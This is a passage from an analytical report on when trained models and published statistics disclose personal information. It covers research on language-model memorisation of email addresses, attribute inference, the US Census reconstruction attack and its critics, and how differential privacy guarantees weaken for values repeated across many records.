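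Even a single remaining copy may not be safe, because the risk also depends on what else is in the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on this text, gave it 25,000 random prompts, and searched the output for the addresses.

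The researchers could not extract some addresses until the model had trained on other people's addresses. They traced this to shared names. For example, an address beginning "john" can become easier to extract when later texts contain other Johns. The researchers identified 177 addresses that had emerged this way. When they repeated the training without the overlapping text, all but 10 stopped appearing.

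Adding addresses had a similar effect. The researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of their collection, but 283 from a model trained on all of it. Part of the increase came from addresses already in the smaller dataset, which usually became easier to extract, in some cases by a factor of more than seven.

Removing addresses also caused new leaks. When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted from the training data and retrained the model from the same starting point, it produced different ones. After four rounds, the same prompts yielded nothing new. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. Retraining on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone does not explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already among the likelier ones in the original model, and the researchers think they had been just below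 the threshold for extraction.

The study tested only email addresses. The same could happen with postal addresses, because they share street and town names. If it does, the company can't rely on an old test of the woman's address after adding or deleting other people's emails.

### Recall or a guess from the prompt

A model that produces a correct personal detail may have inferred it from the prompt rather than memorised it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from training data. Given the text preceding each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia reproduced 13.6 per cent exactly, and the smallest version 2.7 per cent. But if that text contains a person's name and employer, a model may be able to guess the email address.

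Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this explanation in 32 languages. They measured the overlap between each detail and the prompt as the longest string of characters the two shared, divided by the length of the detail. Their largest model reproduced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of telephone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. For telephone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with a high overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero.

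Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the risk. That is a fair criticism of tests that count every correct email address as memorised. It applies less to case B, because the researchers did not select details that recurred often in the training data, and because a home address is harder to guess from a name than an email address is.

*Leak It* instead gave the model the opening of an unrelated document and discounted any identifier that still appeared, on the ground that such identifiers were common everywhere. This check removes a widely published helpline number, but not an email address the model guessed from a name in the correct document, so some of the 12.8 per cent may be guesses.

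The check could also fail in the opposite direction in case B. If 50 repetitions made the model produce the woman's address after many different openings, the check would discount the address as common, although it belongs to one person.

Most of these studies use models that are small and old by the standards of 2026, because researchers need to know exactly what was in the training data. Extraction increased with model size in Pythia, where *Leak It* recovered identifiers from 5.6 per cent of documents using the model with 410 million parameters and from 16.6 per cent using the one with 6.9 billion. The exact percentages may not apply to current commercial models.

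### Stored values and learned patterns

The model in case A can reveal the men's diagnosis without storing anything specific to any one of them. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested when models learn a general rule and when they memorise individual values. They fine-tuned language models on invented job applications and asked for each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule determined from six details in the application. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers. When it was too hard to learn, the models began to associate each number with the applicant's name instead.

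The researchers tested whether the model had learned the rule by giving it new applicants, whose answers it could not have memorised. They tested for memorisation by giving it old applicants' names without the applications, so that it could not apply the rule. The hospital could distinguish a learned pattern from memorisation with the comparison Pilgram and colleagues recommend, which uses people held back from training. If the model is just as confident about a man it never trained on, it has learned a pattern.

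Values that follow no rule are especially likely to be memorised when they are rare. In another test, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these 20 almost perfectly, although its average error on new data looked good. Developers often stop training when that error stops falling, but here it depended largely on the ordinary examples. The error on those kept falling while the model was repeatedly trained on the 20 numbers. An address in an email is at the same risk, since the rest of the text determines when training stops.

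Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found more memorisation with smaller datasets, higher learning rates, and training that continued past the best average result. Carlini, Liu and colleagues had found that exposure reached its maximum at that point, but their secret already ranked first by then, so its exposure could not rise further.

Research on models trained on tables has focused more on patterns. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on synthetic tables, reports that attribute inference against trained models is largely the same task as imputation, in which statisticians fill in missing values from the relationships in a dataset. The two differ mainly in purpose, and a better imputation method is also a better attack. In case A, for example, the outsider treats the diagnosis as a missing value and uses the hospital's model to fill it in.

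Models trained on tables can also memorise individual records. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) studied diffusion models that generate synthetic records and found that a small share of the training records accounted for much of the memorisation. Removing those records reduced memorisation far more than removing the same number at random.

The evidence on classifiers is mixed. Domingo-Ferrer cites a review of membership attacks in which none was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that was not overfitted. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which an attack could identify some patients' membership almost perfectly, although it barely beat chance on average. Neither result affects the 12 men, because an outsider can predict their diagnosis without a membership test.

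A test designed for stored values can therefore miss a learned pattern, and some tests also miss a stored value that recurs.

| Test | Case A: a diagnosis shared by 12 men | Case B: an address in 50 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | At most 1 bit | Detects it, if the alternatives are realistic addresses |
| Completing text from the training data | Does not apply to a model that outputs only a diagnosis | Detects it, most reliably with the original wording |
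| Comparison with a model trained on the other half of the records | Misses it | Misses it, unless all 50 emails are in the same half |
| Predicting the value from what an outsider knows | Detects it | Detects it, if the woman's name is enough |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend the comparison in the third row. They divide the records at random into two halves, train a model on each, and count a value as memorised if one model gives it a much higher probability than the other. This assumes that each secret occurs in only one half. With 50 emails divided at random, about 25 would fall in each half, so both models would learn the address and the difference would largely disappear. Carlini, Liu and colleagues had tried a similar comparison to find secrets, and noted that it was unsound if a secret occurred twice.

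In case B, the company can correct this by putting every email that contains the woman's address in the same half. The hospital could likewise put the records of all 12 men in one half. The comparison would then show that the prediction depends on those records, but not that the model had memorised any one of them, because a model could still predict each man's diagnosis from the other 11 records.

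## When is a correct prediction about a person a disclosure?

Suppose an outsider enters "male, 42" and the postcode into the hospital's model in case A and correctly concludes that a particular man has the diagnosis. Statisticians and computer scientists accept the same facts but disagree about whether the hospital has disclosed anything about him, because they use different baselines. On one view, the hospital plainly has, because the outsider would have given him only a 3 per cent chance of having the diagnosis before using the model. On another view, it hasn't, because the outsider would have reached much the same conclusion from the other 11 men if this man had never been a patient there.

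### Why every useful release reveals something

Later writers turned Dalenius's definition of disclosure into a rule that nobody should learn anything new about an individual from a release. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can obey this rule.

Suppose an outsider knows that a man is 5 cm taller than the average man in his town, but doesn't know the average. A statistical office then publishes the average, 176 cm. The outsider now knows that the man is 181 cm tall, even if the office never measured him.

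The same reasoning applies to any useful release, which must contain some fact that readers could not have worked out beforehand. For any such fact, a reader could have background knowledge that reveals nothing about a person's secret alone but gives it away when combined with the fact. An office can't know what every reader already knows, so it could rule out all such combinations only by publishing nothing useful.

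The knowledge in the height example is contrived, but ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) discusses a large American study, running from the 1950s to the 1970s, that established the link between smoking and cancer. Whether or not a man had taken part in the study, anyone who knew he smoked could then infer that he had a higher risk of cancer, and his insurer may have charged him more.

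Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, accept that such an inference can harm the smoker but deny that it breaches his confidentiality. They argue that calling it a breach would mix up decisions about which research is acceptable with decisions about protecting data. *RAPID* cites Mühlhoff's broader idea of "predictive privacy", which someone violates by estimating a person's sensitive information against their will, if the estimate leads to treatment that affects that person's wellbeing or freedom. By that definition, it makes no difference whether the smoker took part.

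### How the rival tests judge cases A and B

Jarmin and colleagues compare three ways of measuring disclosure risk. In simplified notation, let s be a person's sensitive value, A what an outsider already knows, and R the release.

| Test | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Absolute | P(s given A and R) |
| Prior-to-posterior | P(s given A and R), compared with P(s given A) |
| Counterfactual | P(s given A and R), compared with P(s given A and a release made without the person's data) |

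They explain the tests with a medical analogy. The absolute test is like estimating a patient's chance of dying within a given number of months. The prior-to-posterior test is like comparing that chance before and after a treatment. The counterfactual test is like a clinical trial, which compares treated patients with similar patients who received a placebo.

The next table applies these tests to an outsider who reads the hospital's table of counts (case A) or queries the text generator (case B). It gives the probability that the outsider would assign to the person's true value.

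| Person | Before the release | After the release | After a release without the person's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 men with the diagnosis | 3% | 100% | 92% |
| One of the 970 patients without it | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| The woman whose address is in 50 emails | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |

The 92 per cent comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting the next case. Without one man's record, the outsider sees that all 11 other men have the diagnosis and puts the twelfth man's chance at (11 + 1)/(11 + 2). The figure for the woman assumes that the company leaves out all 50 emails. Leaving out one would change the figure very little.

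An absolute test with a limit of 90 per cent classifies all three predictions as disclosures, provided the generator completes the address reliably. The prior-to-posterior test classifies only the predictions about the man and the woman as disclosures. Under the counterfactual test, only the prediction about the woman is clearly a disclosure, since the man's own record adds just 8 percentage points. If a disclosure requires complete certainty, only the prediction about the man qualifies, because a text generator can invent a plausible address.

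The result for the 970 patients is a good reason to reject the absolute test. An outsider could already guess "no diagnosis" for any of them with 97 per cent confidence, so the hospital would fail the test even if it published nothing. Jarmin and colleagues find that, of the three approaches, the absolute test meets the fewest of their requirements and the counterfactual test the most. They justify the counterfactual baseline by arguing that a person can refuse to take part or return a blank form, so a release without their data gives them the protection they could have given themselves.

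This justification is weak in case A, because the other 11 records would still expose a man who withheld his own. Jarmin and colleagues themselves describe a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postcode have cancer, and say it breaches the men's confidentiality. Yet removing any one of the ten records would hardly change what an outsider could infer. They conclude that no method can meet all their requirements at once.

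One difference between this example and the smoking study is who else the finding applies to. The link between smoking and cancer holds for millions of people who took no part in the research, whereas the pattern in case A describes 12 men and, as far as anyone knows, nobody else. It would become a general finding if researchers traced it to a local cause that also put newcomers at risk. Until then, calling the prediction "statistical" doesn't make it much less personal.

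### The Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 census

The largest test of these ideas in official statistics is a simulated attack by the US Census Bureau. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy research, identifies no other successful attack of this type on real published statistics.

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in 6.2 million occupied blocks, the smallest areas for which the Bureau publishes figures. Some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau swapped some households between areas before making any tables, but it then treated records and tables differently. It released individual records only as a 10 per cent sample and identified only areas with at least 100,000 people, while its tables covered single blocks. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, argue that this distinction was a mistake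 because an outsider can turn the tables back into records. Their attack had three steps:

1. They took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and used optimisation software to find a list of people whose block, sex, age, race and ethnicity would reproduce every count.
2. They matched this list by block, sex and age to a file of named people, and copied the race and ethnicity to each name.
3. They compared the results with those people's confidential census answers.

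The first step can sometimes be done by hand. Separate tables show that the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one list of people fits all its tables. The list includes just one man aged 67 to 69. He was white and 12 of the 16 residents were black, so someone who knew his name, address and age could learn his race, which they would not have guessed from his neighbours.

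An attacker also needs to know whether other lists would fit equally well. Abowd and colleagues calculated, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two lists that fit the tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, the share was zero in 70 per cent of blocks, which had 97 million residents. Nationally, it was at most 20.1 per cent. An outsider could make the same calculation from published data. A share of zero shows only that the list matches the Bureau's file after swapping, so a household in it may come from another area.

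The second step used two files of names. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial suppliers around 2010. The other contained the names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

To judge the results, they needed to know what an attacker could have predicted without the person's own census form. Their example is Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, whether or not she returned her form. Rerunning the attack for each person with that person's form left out would have taken far too much computing, so they compared the attack with two simple ways of guessing. One always picks the most common combination of race and ethnicity in the block, and the other picks each combination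 as often as it occurs in the block.

Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. If the Asian resident had not returned the form, the tables would have shown nine white people, and both guessers would have been wrong about the tenth. If the attack gets that resident's race right, the information must have come from the resident's own form. Abowd and colleagues therefore concentrate on people who differ from the majority in their block. Each person most at risk was also the only one of their sex and age band in the block, and the block had only one possible reconstruction.

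| People and attacker's file | Attack correct | Most common answer correct | Proportional guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial file | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census file | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most at risk, commercial file | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most at risk, census file | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Across the whole population, the attack was slightly more accurate than guessing the most common answer when it used the census file, and less accurate when it used the commercial file. For the people most at risk, the attack was almost always right, while guessing the most common answer was mostly wrong. An average over everyone does not show this difference, just as the average attribution score for case A did not show the 12 men.

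The percentages count only people for whom the attack found a match. The paper's abstract says that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95 per cent accuracy. With the census file, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million, or 68 per cent of the 3.4 million. With the commercial file, it was correct for 560,000 people.

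The commercial result also leaves out people whose block was wrong in the file. Only 106 million of the file's 287 million usable records matched the census on person, block, sex and age band. A real attacker could not tell which addresses were out of date, so they would be right less than 95 per cent of the time.

Abowd and colleagues then repeated the attack on 2010 data protected in other ways. With the noise that the Bureau used in 2020, the attack using the census file made correct predictions for 21.8 per cent of the people most at risk, close to the proportional guess. With swapping instead, the figure was still 97.4 per cent when 5 per cent of households were swapped and 77.9 per cent when half were.

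The study provides strong evidence about people who differ from their neighbours, but it did not test for group disclosure. If everyone in a block had the same race and ethnicity, the simple guess would be right about all of them, and the attack would show no improvement over it. For the same reason, the attack would show no improvement for the 12 men in case A.

### Chance matches and multiple solutions

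Ruggles and Van Riper objected that most of the Bureau's matches could have occurred by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), by Paul Francis, describes their test. They created artificial blocks from the national distributions of age, sex and block size, then "reconstructed" them by drawing new ages and sexes at random. They assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78 per cent of the time, because on average 78 per cent of people belong to the majority in their block. By chance, 41 per cent of records matched on all five characteristics, compared with 45 per cent in the Bureau's attack with commercial data.

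Abowd and colleagues reply that this method exaggerates chance matches, because it lets one common type of record match many people, whereas they used each record only once. They concede that simple guesses do about as well as the attack on average, but only "if one ignores nonmodal and vulnerable populations", meaning people who differ from their block's majority.

Guessing the most common answer succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, so chance can't explain a success rate of 95 per cent. But the reply also narrows the original claim. In a 2021 court declaration, Abowd had said that the attack could confirm the identities of as many as 179 million people. Ruggles and Van Riper's objection is a good one against that figure, because it includes many people whose race and ethnicity anyone could have guessed.

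Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that the published tables are consistent with a practically infinite number of reconstructions. He considers 13 black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 in one census tract in Wyoming, an area made up of many blocks. The tables show how many of the men live in each block, but give their exact ages only for the whole tract: one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29. The number of ways to assign these ages to the men is:

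13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880

Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions of all 338 men aged 25 to 29 in the tract and matched each to a simulated file of names. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16 per cent of records. No record received the same name in all ten. He concludes that an attacker who relied on a single reconstruction would have no reason to trust the result. In 2023 he and Domingo-Ferrer extended the criticism in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*.

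This argument is convincing for exact ages, but an attacker may not need them. If a block has only one man aged 25 to 29, someone who knows roughly how old he is can find his record, and every reconstruction will give the same race for him if the tables allow only one. Muralidhar himself lists the sex, age band, race and ethnicity of all 13 such men in another Wyoming block directly from the tables, and says that only their exact ages are missing. Nationally, Abowd and colleagues found that their reconstructed records agreed with the original census for 46.6 per cent of people when they required the exact age and 91.9 per cent when they used age bands.

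Another critique, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), disputes the Bureau's claim that only advances in computing made the attack possible. It argues that for over 90 per cent of the population, reconstruction involves little more than looking up a set of tables. But Abowd and colleagues point out that if the attack is that simple, more people can carry it out.

The critique makes a stronger argument about what else an attacker could learn. Many people don't mind others knowing their race, so Abowd and colleagues suggest that similar attacks might reveal whether someone has a same-sex spouse or an adopted child. *Escalation of Commitment* replies that the Bureau has never published a reconstruction that includes family relationships. The tables on family relationships lack the detailed cross-classifications that exist for age, sex and race, so many different reconstructions would probably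 fit them.

The results may not carry over to other reconstruction methods either. In a separate attack on census tables, Dick, Dwork and colleagues made many reconstructions and ranked records by how often they appeared. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) found that the rare records in those reconstructions almost never existed in the real data, so the method is of little use for finding unusual people, who were most at risk in the Bureau's attack.

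*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues respond that attackers have no incentive to report their successes, and that the Bureau doesn't normally confirm suspected breaches. The simulated attack showed that an outsider could learn some people's answers, but not that anyone had tried.

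### Attribute inference attacks on models

Researchers have had the same argument about trained models. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson et al., 2014) examined a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The model uses a patient's age and other personal details, along with genetic markers, which matter because people with certain genes need a lower dose. The paper showed that an attacker who knows a patient's actual dose and other details can use the model to infer the patient's genetic markers. The attacker tries each possible marker and chooses the one that best explains the dose, allowing for how common each marker is.

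This attack could also succeed against patients whose records the developers never used, because the genes affect the dose anyone needs. The model discloses those patients' genetic markers too under the prior-to-posterior test, but under the counterfactual test it discloses a patient's marker only to the extent that training on that patient's record improves the attack.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attacks on models to imputation by someone who doesn't have the model but knows how the characteristics are related in the population. Attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything that imputation would not have revealed. But attackers who had the model's parameters could reliably identify some training records that had the sensitive value and that imputation missed.

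Their results show that an attack's accuracy means little without an imputation baseline. But an organisation that releases a model can still be responsible for what imputation reveals, because imputation requires knowing the relationships in the data, and the model may be an outsider's only source for them. In case A, an outsider could predict the men's diagnosis without the hospital's model only if they already had similar local health records.

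### A Dutch model that predicts who will move house

Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2023), in *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, tested an attack on a type of model that a statistical office might want to publish. Two of them worked at Statistics Netherlands. The model predicts whether a person will move house within two years, and its predictions could replace a question in a housing survey. They trained it on 2013 data drawn from a dataset of about 150,000 people, using gender, income and 30 other characteristics.

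Their attacker can query the model and knows every characteristic of each target except the sensitive one, including whether the person moved. The attacker also has the published marginals, which show how common each value is in the training data. To infer someone's gender, the attacker queries the model once with "man" and once with "woman". If the model correctly predicts whether the person moved for only one of these values, the attacker chooses that value. Otherwise, the attacker guesses from the marginals. The baseline attacker guesses everyone's gender from the marginals alone.

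Slokom and colleagues tried the attack on 2,904 people from each of several groups. The table shows how often the attacker was right when the model indicated a single value.

| Targets | Gender | Age group | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data, attacker has 2013 details | 92 of 92 | 37 of 38 | 37 of 37 |
| In the training data, attacker has 2015 details | 42 of 86 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 31 |
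| Not in the training data | 148 of 281 | 16 of 72 | 24 of 58 |
| In the training data, model trained on synthetic data | 35 of 79 | 7 of 17 | 6 of 27 |

The attacker inferred gender correctly every time for people in the training data, but only 53 per cent of the time for people outside it. A general pattern can't explain this difference. The model had apparently fitted some training records so closely that entering the wrong gender turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one. This is a disclosure under both the counterfactual test and the prior-to-posterior test.

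It affected few people, however. The model pointed to a single gender for 92 of the 2,904 targets (about 3 per cent), and the attacker had to guess for the rest. The overall F1 score for gender (1 is perfect) therefore rose only from 0.498 with the marginals alone to 0.516 with the model. For income, it rose from 0.198 to 0.211. An office that looked only at these scores might conclude that the model was safe.

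The attack also required details that matched the training records. When the attacker had newer details, from 2015, the attack did no better than chance at inferring gender. Training the model on synthetic data weakened the attack similarly, and the model still predicted who would move almost as well.

### Does an attacker need complete data and identical values?

In his sceptical review of such attacks, Domingo-Ferrer relies on the two conditions described earlier: a membership attack gives certainty only if the training data cover the whole population and all records matching the target have a similar sensitive value. If the data cover only part of the population, the matching records may belong to other people like the target, so the target can plausibly deny being included.

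He adds that a developer can easily prevent both conditions by training on a sample and ensuring that sensitive values vary among people with similar characteristics. He is right about what certainty requires, but he defines attribute disclosure as determining a value "with great precision", which is a lower standard. Statistical offices don't require certainty either. Under the p% rule, a cell is unsafe if one firm can estimate another's turnover too closely.

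Under a lower standard, sampling does little to protect the men in case A. Suppose the hospital trains its model on only six of the 12 records. Any of the men can now plausibly deny that his record was used, but that doesn't help him deny the diagnosis, because all six records show it. By the same formula as before, an outsider would give a man whose record was left out a (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88 per cent, chance of having it.

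Sampling also protects people less when the attacker knows a lot about them. Domingo-Ferrer cites evidence that as a sample gets smaller, a person who is unique in it becomes less likely to be unique in the population. Jarmin and colleagues say that being unique in a sample still often strongly predicts being unique in the population. The number of known characteristics can explain the difference, because many people share an age and postcode but hardly anyone shares 30 characteristics. If only one record matches, the condition that all matching records agree is automatically met.

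The Dutch experiment supports both sides of this argument. Although the training data covered a small part of the population, the attacker inferred gender correctly in all 92 cases. But this attacker knew who was in the training data. If the attacker had faced equal numbers of people inside and outside it and could not tell them apart, 240 of the 373 inferences (64 per cent) would have been correct. Uncertainty about membership would therefore have protected people considerably, as Domingo-Ferrer argues.

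He is also sceptical about attacks that reconstruct training data. He compares guessing a record to guessing a cryptographic key, because trying every possibility is infeasible if the record contains 64 bits of information or more. That is a fair point about whole documents or images, but a single attribute can contain much less information. In a country with 30 million addresses, identifying one takes about 25 bits. In case B the attacker doesn't need to search, because the generator produces the address when prompted with the woman's name.

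Domingo-Ferrer calls such prompting a guessing exercise, and notes that an attacker without the training data has no objective way to tell whether the output came from that data. In case B, however, the attacker wants to know where the woman lives, and can check the address against a public register or by going there. It doesn't matter to the attacker whether the model memorised the address, though it does matter to the company that has to fix the model.

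The review also dismisses attacks that infer general properties of a training set, because such properties describe no particular person. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) gives reasons for keeping some of them secret. For example, a hospital may not want to reveal what share of its patients have a disease, even if the rate in the wider population is public. In case A, the share among the 12 men is 100 per cent, so this general property is also a fact about each of them. Domingo-Ferrer allows an exception where the training data describe only one or a few people, but discusses it only for systems in which each person's device trains on its own data.

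Research from 2025 and 2026 supports some of Domingo-Ferrer's scepticism. Luo and colleagues found that language models had guessed many supposedly memorised email addresses and telephone numbers from clues in the prompt. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study in which membership attacks on large language models' pre-training data barely beat random guessing. The same study found that models were far more vulnerable to attacks on their fine-tuning data, and a company would probably use fine-tuning to train a generator on 10,000 emails.

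Other recent results fit less well with a general conclusion that the risk is small. Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses from a fine-tuned model without first finding out whose data it contained. The attack on medical imaging models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite, the census attack and the Dutch experiment all had unremarkable average results but were highly accurate for a minority of people. Domingo-Ferrer's argument is therefore more convincing for the typical person in a large and varied training set than for the people most at risk.

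## What does differential privacy guarantee for a value found in many records?

The limit that differential privacy sets applies to everyone, including the people most at risk, and not just on average. But it covers one unit of data at a time, so a person's protection depends on what the developers count as a unit and how many units contain the person's secret.

### Epsilon, delta and composition

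Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one unit, such as the text of one email. A randomised procedure M, such as training a model with added noise, is differentially private if every set S of possible outputs satisfies:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. If δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. By Bayes' rule, an outsider who sees the output can then raise their odds on any claim about that unit by a factor of at most e^ε, even if they already know every other record.

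| Epsilon | Odds rise by a factor of at most | A 50 per cent guess becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, say that in theory an epsilon of up to 1 gives good protection, which weakens rapidly as epsilon rises, but that values of 10 or more are common.

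*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes delta as a small probability that the limit will fail, possibly completely, so developers set it very low.

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, shows how the definition works and is the simplest example in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025). Before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and the second toss determines their answer. A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

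Epsilons and deltas add up when someone analyses the same data more than once, a property called composition. If the hospital in case A trains two models on the same patients, each with an epsilon of 1, the pair has an epsilon of at most 2. Processing the output further, for example by querying a released model, does not weaken the guarantee.

### How noisy training works

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats these steps many times:

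1. Choose a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that record.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. Use the noisy total to adjust the parameters slightly.

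Clipping stops any single record from moving the parameters by more than C in one round, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Random batches also help, because a record has no direct effect in the rounds that leave it out.

For any outcome of a round, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely that outcome is with one dataset than with the other. The noise is random, so the loss is too. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total loss. It computes the distribution of the loss for each round, combines the distributions for all rounds, and finds the epsilon that holds for the chosen delta (Ganesh, 2024, *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*).

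Tracking the combined privacy loss over all rounds gives a much tighter guarantee than adding up a separate epsilon for each round, because random losses partly cancel out. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for Gaussian noise, using a parameter μ that measures how far one unit can shift the result relative to the noise. The squares of μ add up, so 100 rounds with a μ of 0.1 have a combined μ of 1, whereas adding the μ values themselves would give 10.

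### Fifty emails with the same address

Clipping limits each email's effect separately, so if several of the 50 emails in case B are in the same batch, each can move the parameters by up to C towards producing the same address.

To see how far the guarantee weakens, imagine changing the woman's address in one email at a time. This produces a chain of datasets from D₀, which has her real address in all 50 emails, to D₅₀, which has a different address in all of them. Each step changes one email, so each step can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. With δ at zero, the first two steps give:

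P(M(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S)

After k steps the factor is e^(kε). A guarantee of ε for one record is therefore a guarantee of kε for a group of k records, a property known as group privacy. If δ is above zero, every step adds another δ, and the later steps multiply the ones before. The total is:

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

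An epsilon of 0.1 per email gives a much weaker guarantee for 50 emails together, because epsilon rises to 5 and delta grows about 1,400 times. Leaving delta aside, an outsider's odds on the woman's address can increase up to about 148 times. How much the outsider learns depends on what they already know. Someone who knows only that she lives in a country with 30 million addresses could go from odds of 1 in 30 million to about 1 in 200,000, which is still too low to be useful. Someone who has narrowed it down to ten houses could become 94 per cent sure of the right one.

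With an epsilon of 2 per email, the total is 100. The odds could then rise by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³ without violating the guarantee, which is enough to make even the outsider who started with 30 million possible addresses practically certain.

These figures are upper limits, and a real model may reveal much less. Ganesh calculated the guarantee for groups directly instead of converting the guarantee for one record. In one common test setting, a widely used program that relied on the conversion reported an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more records, while his method gave a finite epsilon that grew almost in proportion to group size. Calculating the guarantee directly therefore avoids the rapid growth in delta, but the epsilon for 50 emails is still roughly 50 times the epsilon for one.

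### Twelve men with the same diagnosis

Suppose each of the 12 men in case A answers a coin-toss survey about his diagnosis. Each can plausibly deny that his answer was true. But on average nine of the 12 will say "yes", compared with three if none had the diagnosis. An outsider who sees nine "yes" answers can conclude that the diagnosis is very common in this group.

A model trained with an epsilon of about 1 per patient can learn the same pattern, because the guarantee limits only how much any one man's record can affect the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the inventors of differential privacy designed it to let analysts learn, rather than hide, facts about a population.

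A small enough epsilon would hide the group's diagnosis too. At an epsilon of 0.1, each man would give his true answer only 52.5 per cent of the time. An average of 6.3 men would say "yes" if all 12 had the diagnosis, compared with 5.7 if none did. By group privacy, the 12 records together have an epsilon of 12 times 0.1, or 1.2. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 3 per cent chance that all 12 men had the diagnosis, and otherwise that none did. Seeing the answers could raise that estimate to at most about 9 per cent.

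But the hospital's researchers would miss the cluster as well. At an epsilon of 1, the 12 records together have an epsilon of 12, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 163,000. No setting lets the researchers see the cluster in the released model while hiding it from the model's other users.

### Protecting all of a user's data

In case B the company can choose a larger unit. User-level differential privacy compares datasets that differ in all of one user's data. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), an early paper on the subject, uses this unit because every typed word affects training, so one person may contribute many thousands of examples.

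In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran tests on the Enron emails, treating each sender as one user. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, and the busiest had 5,049. With an epsilon of 0.1 per email, the total epsilon would be 0.2 for the median sender and about 505 for the busiest.

One way to give every sender the same protection is to keep at most k emails from each sender and add enough noise to protect any group of k emails. Another is to select a batch of senders in each training round, average the gradients of each sender's emails, and clip that average. Clipping limits a sender with 5,000 emails to the same maximum influence on a round as a sender with one.

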